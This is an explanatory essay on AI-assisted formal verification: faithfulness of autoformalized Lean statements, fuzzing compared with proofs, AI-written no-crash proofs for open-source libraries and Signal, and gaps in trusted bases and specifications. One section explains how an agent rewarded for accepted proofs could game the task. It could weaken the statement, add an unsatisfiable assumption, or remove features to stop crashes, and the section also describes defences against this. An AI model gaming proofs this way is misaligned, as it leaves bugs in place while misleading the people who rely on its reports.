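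The judges were somewhat too strict. People reviewed all 67 statements that had compiled but that the judges had not accepted, and found 13 faithful and 54 unfaithful. An expert checked a sample of the accepted statements and found about 4% wrong. Together these figures suggest that about 61% of the translations were faithful, far below the share that compiled.

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 more with writing statements that compiled than with preserving the original meaning. Without tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of accepted translations nearly tripled, but the number of statements that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles may change its meaning.

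One of the errors arose because Lean's mathematical library gives the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has no inverse, a definition few mathematicians would expect. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix (the equivalent of the number 1) if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. A set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the formal assumptions, since 0 × 0 is 0 and the "inverse" of 0 is 0. But it does not contain the identity matrix, so the translated statement was false. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation full marks.

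Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each model. A closer review classified only 4 of the 54 rejected statements as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, partly on its own statements, and nobody reviewed the accepted statements, so the true error rate is unknown, but it has probably fallen a long way.

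### Reading the statement

People make the final check that a formal statement means the same as the informal original. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify the statements. This takes time even for experts. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four of them spent about eight person-months marking where pairs of informal and formal statements differed. Without more context, it was impossible to decide whether some pairs matched, because the original wording allowed several readings.

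In recent research, the statement to be proved can be very long. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably have made such a precise theorem false, as it did with Fermat and 0. The argument is much weaker for mistakes like the one with 3ˣ = 5, which make a statement easier to prove.

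Authors can test for that kind of mistake by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Lean can prove that 3ˣ = 5 has a solution in the real numbers but none in the natural numbers, so this test would have exposed the error in Kimina's translation immediately. The test does not catch every error, but even an unreliable model can supply the answer, because Lean can check it.

These methods all need a question that someone can state formally. Mathematics has more such questions than any other field, which helps to explain why AI has advanced so quickly there. A learned model still has to find the proof, and it may try many bad ideas first, but they don't make the result less certain. Nobody can yet write a formal statement of "this treatment is safe for this patient", so a kernel can't check it. Software falls between mathematics and medicine, since a programmer can state exactly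 what a sorting program should do, but not what makes an app pleasant to use.

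## Software: testing samples against proving all inputs

A sorting program should return the items it received, in order. A developer can check that [2, 10, 5, 4] becomes [2, 4, 5, 10], but this test covers only one list. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who does not think to test an unusual case probably did not think of it when writing the program either.

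In property-based testing, the developer instead states a general rule, and a testing program generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For sorting, Maaz and colleagues give the rule that no item in the result is larger than the next one. This rule is incomplete, because a program that always returned an empty list would never break it. A full specification would also require the result to contain exactly the same items as the input.

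Fuzzing doesn't need such rules because it mainly looks for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a few sample files, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. After millions of runs, this often produces files that no developer would have thought of.

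But a fuzzer tries only a sample of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover them all. The number of possible files smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even a trillion runs would test almost none of them.

### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a program copies its input into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, with 1,000 positions numbered 0 to 999. It then writes a 0 after the last byte to mark the end. Before copying, it measures the length of the input, n, and rejects the input if n is greater than 1,000. Writing outside the buffer could damage other data, and attackers can sometimes use such errors to take over a computer. To prove that the program never does so, one could reason like this:

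1. Copying starts at position 0, moves up one position after each byte and stops after n bytes. The program therefore copies bytes only to positions below n.
2. The length check ensures that n is at most 1,000, so those positions are at most 999 and lie inside the buffer.
3. The final 0 goes to position n. This is inside the buffer if n is at most 999, but the length check also allows 1,000.

The proof fails at the third step because an input of exactly 1,000 bytes makes the program write one byte too far. The programmer should have rejected inputs of 1,000 bytes or more. As in the earlier comparison problem, the error occurs when the two numbers are equal. After the correction, the same three steps prove the property for inputs of every length and content, without running the program.

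A fuzzer finds this bug only if it tries an input of exactly 1,000 bytes, which it may well do. If the buffer held 20 million bytes, the fuzzer would probably never try an input of the required size, because fuzzers favor small inputs, which run faster.

### From 239 tests to 239 proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so they had already been tested extensively.

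EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. Each library came with fuzz tests, small programs that each pass arbitrary bytes to one of its entry points.

1. The researchers took the compiled version of a fuzz test, which consists of machine instructions for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design.
2. They turned the test's expected outcome into a formal statement. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition that the programmers expected always to hold).
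3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
4. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proof.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks. It also patched bugs it found along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. A proof for every input under 64 MB rules out even crashes that only one rare input triggers, such as the input of exactly 20 million bytes in the buffer example, which a fuzzer would probably never try.

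If a bug can make a program crash on an input under 64 MB, the statement is false, and a sound kernel won't accept a proof of it. But a failed proof attempt doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug, because the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. Anthropic is publishing the statements it could not prove, along with many of the proofs.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives a total proof length that averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the same project at a billion lines, so Smith and Keles may be counting different things.

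### What the 239 proofs leave out

A program that exits normally may still give a wrong answer. For example, an image library could be proved to exit normally even if it turned every photograph black. The proofs also cover only the chosen entry points, so other parts of a library may crash.

The computer in the proofs is also a mathematical model. It runs one program with a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and a fixed amount of memory, under a simplified version of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledges, and with a different standard library, the code that handles basic tasks such as reading files. The proofs are about the compiled instructions, which are different on those systems even if the source code is the same.

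Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the more common combination is. Even a simple program calls a function that compares two pieces of text. In the library used for the RISC-V proofs, this function has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps to another place in the code. The version that the usual Linux library uses on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and every jump can add cases to the proof.

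Leip's team proved a security property for a complete x86 program about six weeks after starting the project. The proof assumes the exact processor of the team's development machine, a system that never refuses two kinds of request for memory, and no outside interference. The proven property also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its own code. These conditions make the result much narrower than "this program is safe", but anyone can read them and decide whether they are acceptable. Fuzzing provides no comparable list, because nobody knows exactly which inputs its random changes would eventually have produced.

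### Signal and seL4

Freedom from crashes is the same property for every program, but a messaging app also needs properties of its own, such as keeping messages secret. A sound design alone does not ensure secrecy, because a programming error can still expose messages. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in November that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions.

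According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers selected guarantees for a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. It does not cover the rest of Signal's library or the phone app. Proofs about cryptography also typically assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, which no one has been able to prove.

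Until recently, work like this took experts years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel whose developers published their proof in 2009. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls access to memory and the processor.

| Project | Program | Property | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | Does exactly what its specification says | 200,000 |
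| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 tests of 123 libraries | Exits normally on every input under 64 MB | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Test program for Signal | Selected security guarantees | Over 3 million |

EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million lines for Signal, again perhaps because it counts differently. The figures for seL4 come from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), which puts the effort at 20 person-years, or about 10,000 lines of proof per person per year. At that pace, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. The comparison is very rough, because proofs about machine instructions need more lines than proofs about source code, and there is more reason to keep a proof short when a person writes it than when a model does. The property proved for seL4 is also much stronger, since it covers what the microkernel does on every input, while the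 proofs for the 123 libraries establish only that certain things never happen.

The work required had kept verification rare. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives another example, CompCert, which translates C into machine instructions and has proofs eight times as long as its code. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this, because a model can keep guessing until the checker accepts a proof. He wrote that he would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. The 2026 projects suggest that he was right about AI reducing the work. His preference also depends on what the proof establishes, and deciding what to prove is harder to automate.

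In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians study and reuse its proof, and that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for this to happen. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to the old case against verification now that engineers are excited about the method. People don't have to read the proof itself if a kernel checks every step, but they still have to study the statement and the model of the machine. Leip argues that this is manageable, because many proofs can share one machine model and the statements are much shorter than the proofs.

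### A verified program with bugs around it

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, together with proofs that it works. One of the main theorems concerns any data smaller than 1 gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

In words, compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original. Like the sorting rule, this theorem is not a full specification, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The program also has proofs about the compression format.

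The blogger kirancodes tested the program that April and described the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. An AI agent, a version of Claude, did the testing. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code had been verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known attacks against similar software.

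The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in the verified code. By the 3/n rule from aircraft testing, this would suggest a failure rate below about 1 in 35 million, but only for files like those the fuzzers produced, and only if the runs were independent. The runs weren't independent, because fuzzers build new files from old ones. The proofs don't depend on which files were tested, so they are stronger evidence for the properties they cover. The fuzzing also tested what the proofs didn't cover, and found two bugs there.

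One bug was in the archive parser, the part that reads a ZIP file's list of contents. A ZIP file records the size of each item inside it. The parser used this number without checking it, so a 156-byte file could list its contents as several billion gigabytes. The program then tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. An ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so the crash did not contradict any theorem.

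The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime gets 23. It then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Another 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

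### The trusted base

The runtime is part of the trusted base, as is the kernel whose bug produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Unlike the kernel bug, the runtime bug did not make Lean accept a false theorem. The theorem about lean-zip is still true because it describes mathematical functions, which do not run out of memory. The runtime bug meant that the running program could behave differently from those functions.

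For lean-zip, the trusted base includes at least these parts:

- the kernel, which has to reject invalid proofs
- the theorems and definitions, which have to say what people think they say
- the compiler, which turns Lean code into machine instructions
- the runtime, which handles memory and files
- the operating system and the processor.

Proving a property of the compiled program, as the October and November projects did, shortens this list. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, because the proof is about the instructions it produced, whether or not it translated the source code correctly. If the compiled file includes the runtime, the proof has to cover the runtime's instructions too. Someone trying to prove that a compiled lean-zip has no memory errors would therefore have encountered the faulty sum. However, the proof is much longer, and people have to trust a model of the processor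 and of Linux instead. Keles considers the remaining trusted base still huge.

Some older evidence also suggests that bugs tend to occur in the unverified code around verified code. In 2011 a team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, a form of fuzzing. According to kirancodes, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but found some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Fuzzing and proof therefore work well together when proof covers the central code and fuzzing tests the surrounding code and the proof's assumptions.

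### Models that do not match the program

In many projects, a language model reads the source code, writes a simplified description of it in a formal language, and then proves properties of that description, not of the compiled program. If the description is wrong, even a valid proof may establish nothing about the program.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence of how often this happens. One source is SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe real systems in TLA+, a language for systems whose parts run at the same time. Nearly 100% of the descriptions had correct syntax, but only about 46% conformed to the code. Mathematics has a similar gap between statements that compile and statements that are faithful.

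The SysMoBench team once asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database spread over several servers, uses a method called Raft to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. The mistake is natural for a model that has seen the paper many times in training, and is similar to using the familiar tax brackets instead of the official table.

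Another description misrepresented how ZooKeeper, a system that helps servers coordinate, stores votes when the servers elect a leader. The real code keeps only each server's latest vote, but the description kept every vote in a set. If a server switched its vote from A to B, the description would still contain the vote for A, and a proof about the description could depend on a vote that no longer exists in the real system.

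Even a wrong formal description of a program can help find bugs, because writing it forces the model to examine the code closely. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Each fix is valuable if the bug is real, which a developer can confirm in the code. If the description shows no further bugs, that is much weaker evidence that the program has none.

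Tolmach and Klaus recommend replacing the language model's reading of the code with a conventional translator that follows fixed rules. As with other symbolic programs, correcting one faulty rule repairs every translation that used it. An easier check is to run the description and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the view that proofs need expert help. But the benchmark results support them, and the random-input check takes little work.

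### Making the statement easier to prove

The specification can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so having a second model review the specification is useful but not sufficient.

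Training can add to the problem of honest mistakes. If developers reward an agent whenever the kernel accepts its proof, training favors whatever gets a proof accepted, including changes to the statement being proved. For example, an agent might have to prove that the program with the 1,000-byte buffer never writes outside the buffer for any input of up to 1,000 bytes. The bug makes this false. The agent could correct the length check, as the developer wants, or it could change "up to 1,000 bytes" to "up to 999 bytes" in the statement. The kernel would accept the new proof, and the bug would remain. Adding an assumption that no input satisfies would also get a proof accepted, as it did with the equation 3ˣ = 5.

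The obvious defense is to choose the statement in advance and not let the agent change it. Keles notes that a program called comparator, which checks that a Lean proof establishes a given statement, is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs. The October project had a similar safeguard: its statements came from existing fuzz tests and one general property, so Claude could not choose something easier to prove. Claude could still change the program, though, and could stop the crashes by removing a troublesome feature, so someone who knows the library has to review the patches.

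### Software without an agreed specification

For much software, nobody has written down what it should do, and people might not agree if they tried. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear task that engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. He thinks it hopeless to call software like the user interface "formally verified". He would drop the phrase for all software and have people say which properties of which program they have proved.

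Even a simple function can have an unclear specification. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads the documentation of Python libraries, infers rules and tests them. It reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Most people would accept the agent's rule that the result must be a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that the behavior was intended. The function can also use the older Julian calendar, whose dates fall on different weekdays from those of the modern one.

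Such misunderstandings were common. The researchers checked 50 of the agent's 984 reports and found that 56% described real bugs. Among the reports that a second step had ranked highest, 86% did. One of the real bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should return only positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones. The maintainers accepted a fix. One true rule and a few thousand random inputs were enough to find this bug, without a proof or a complete specification of NumPy.

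Some of the most useful proofs also don't need a complete specification. Hardly anyone wants a library to crash or write outside its memory, so Anthropic and Theorem could use the same property for 123 libraries without asking what each was for. This answers the objection well, but only for bugs of that type. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break a program's own unwritten rules and rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. For example, an online shop that applies a discount twice does not crash. The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

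Tests are probably enough for much software. If a recipe app shows a photograph in the wrong place on one phone in a million, its developers can wait for a complaint and fix it. Keles points out that a test failure also has an advantage over a proof, because anyone can run the failing input and see the problem. To rely on a proof, people have to understand the statement, the model and the assumptions, and a mistake in any of these may undermine the proof.

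The case for testing is weaker when attackers are looking for the rare inputs that make a program fail. A fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs, but an attacker needs just one bad file and can send it to millions of computers. According to Anthropic, AI can now find and exploit such bugs easily, so their rarity offers less protection than it used to. Code that reads files from strangers, handles cryptographic keys or separates one program from another is a good candidate for proof, and people can agree on which properties to prove for much of it.

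*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, describes two barriers besides cost. Suitable tools may not exist, and developers may not adopt verified code even when it is available. Adoption matters for the October project because, where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies to the patched version, and people who run the old version still have the bug. The proof also covers one particular compiled file, so somebody has to prove the property again when the maintainers next change the library.
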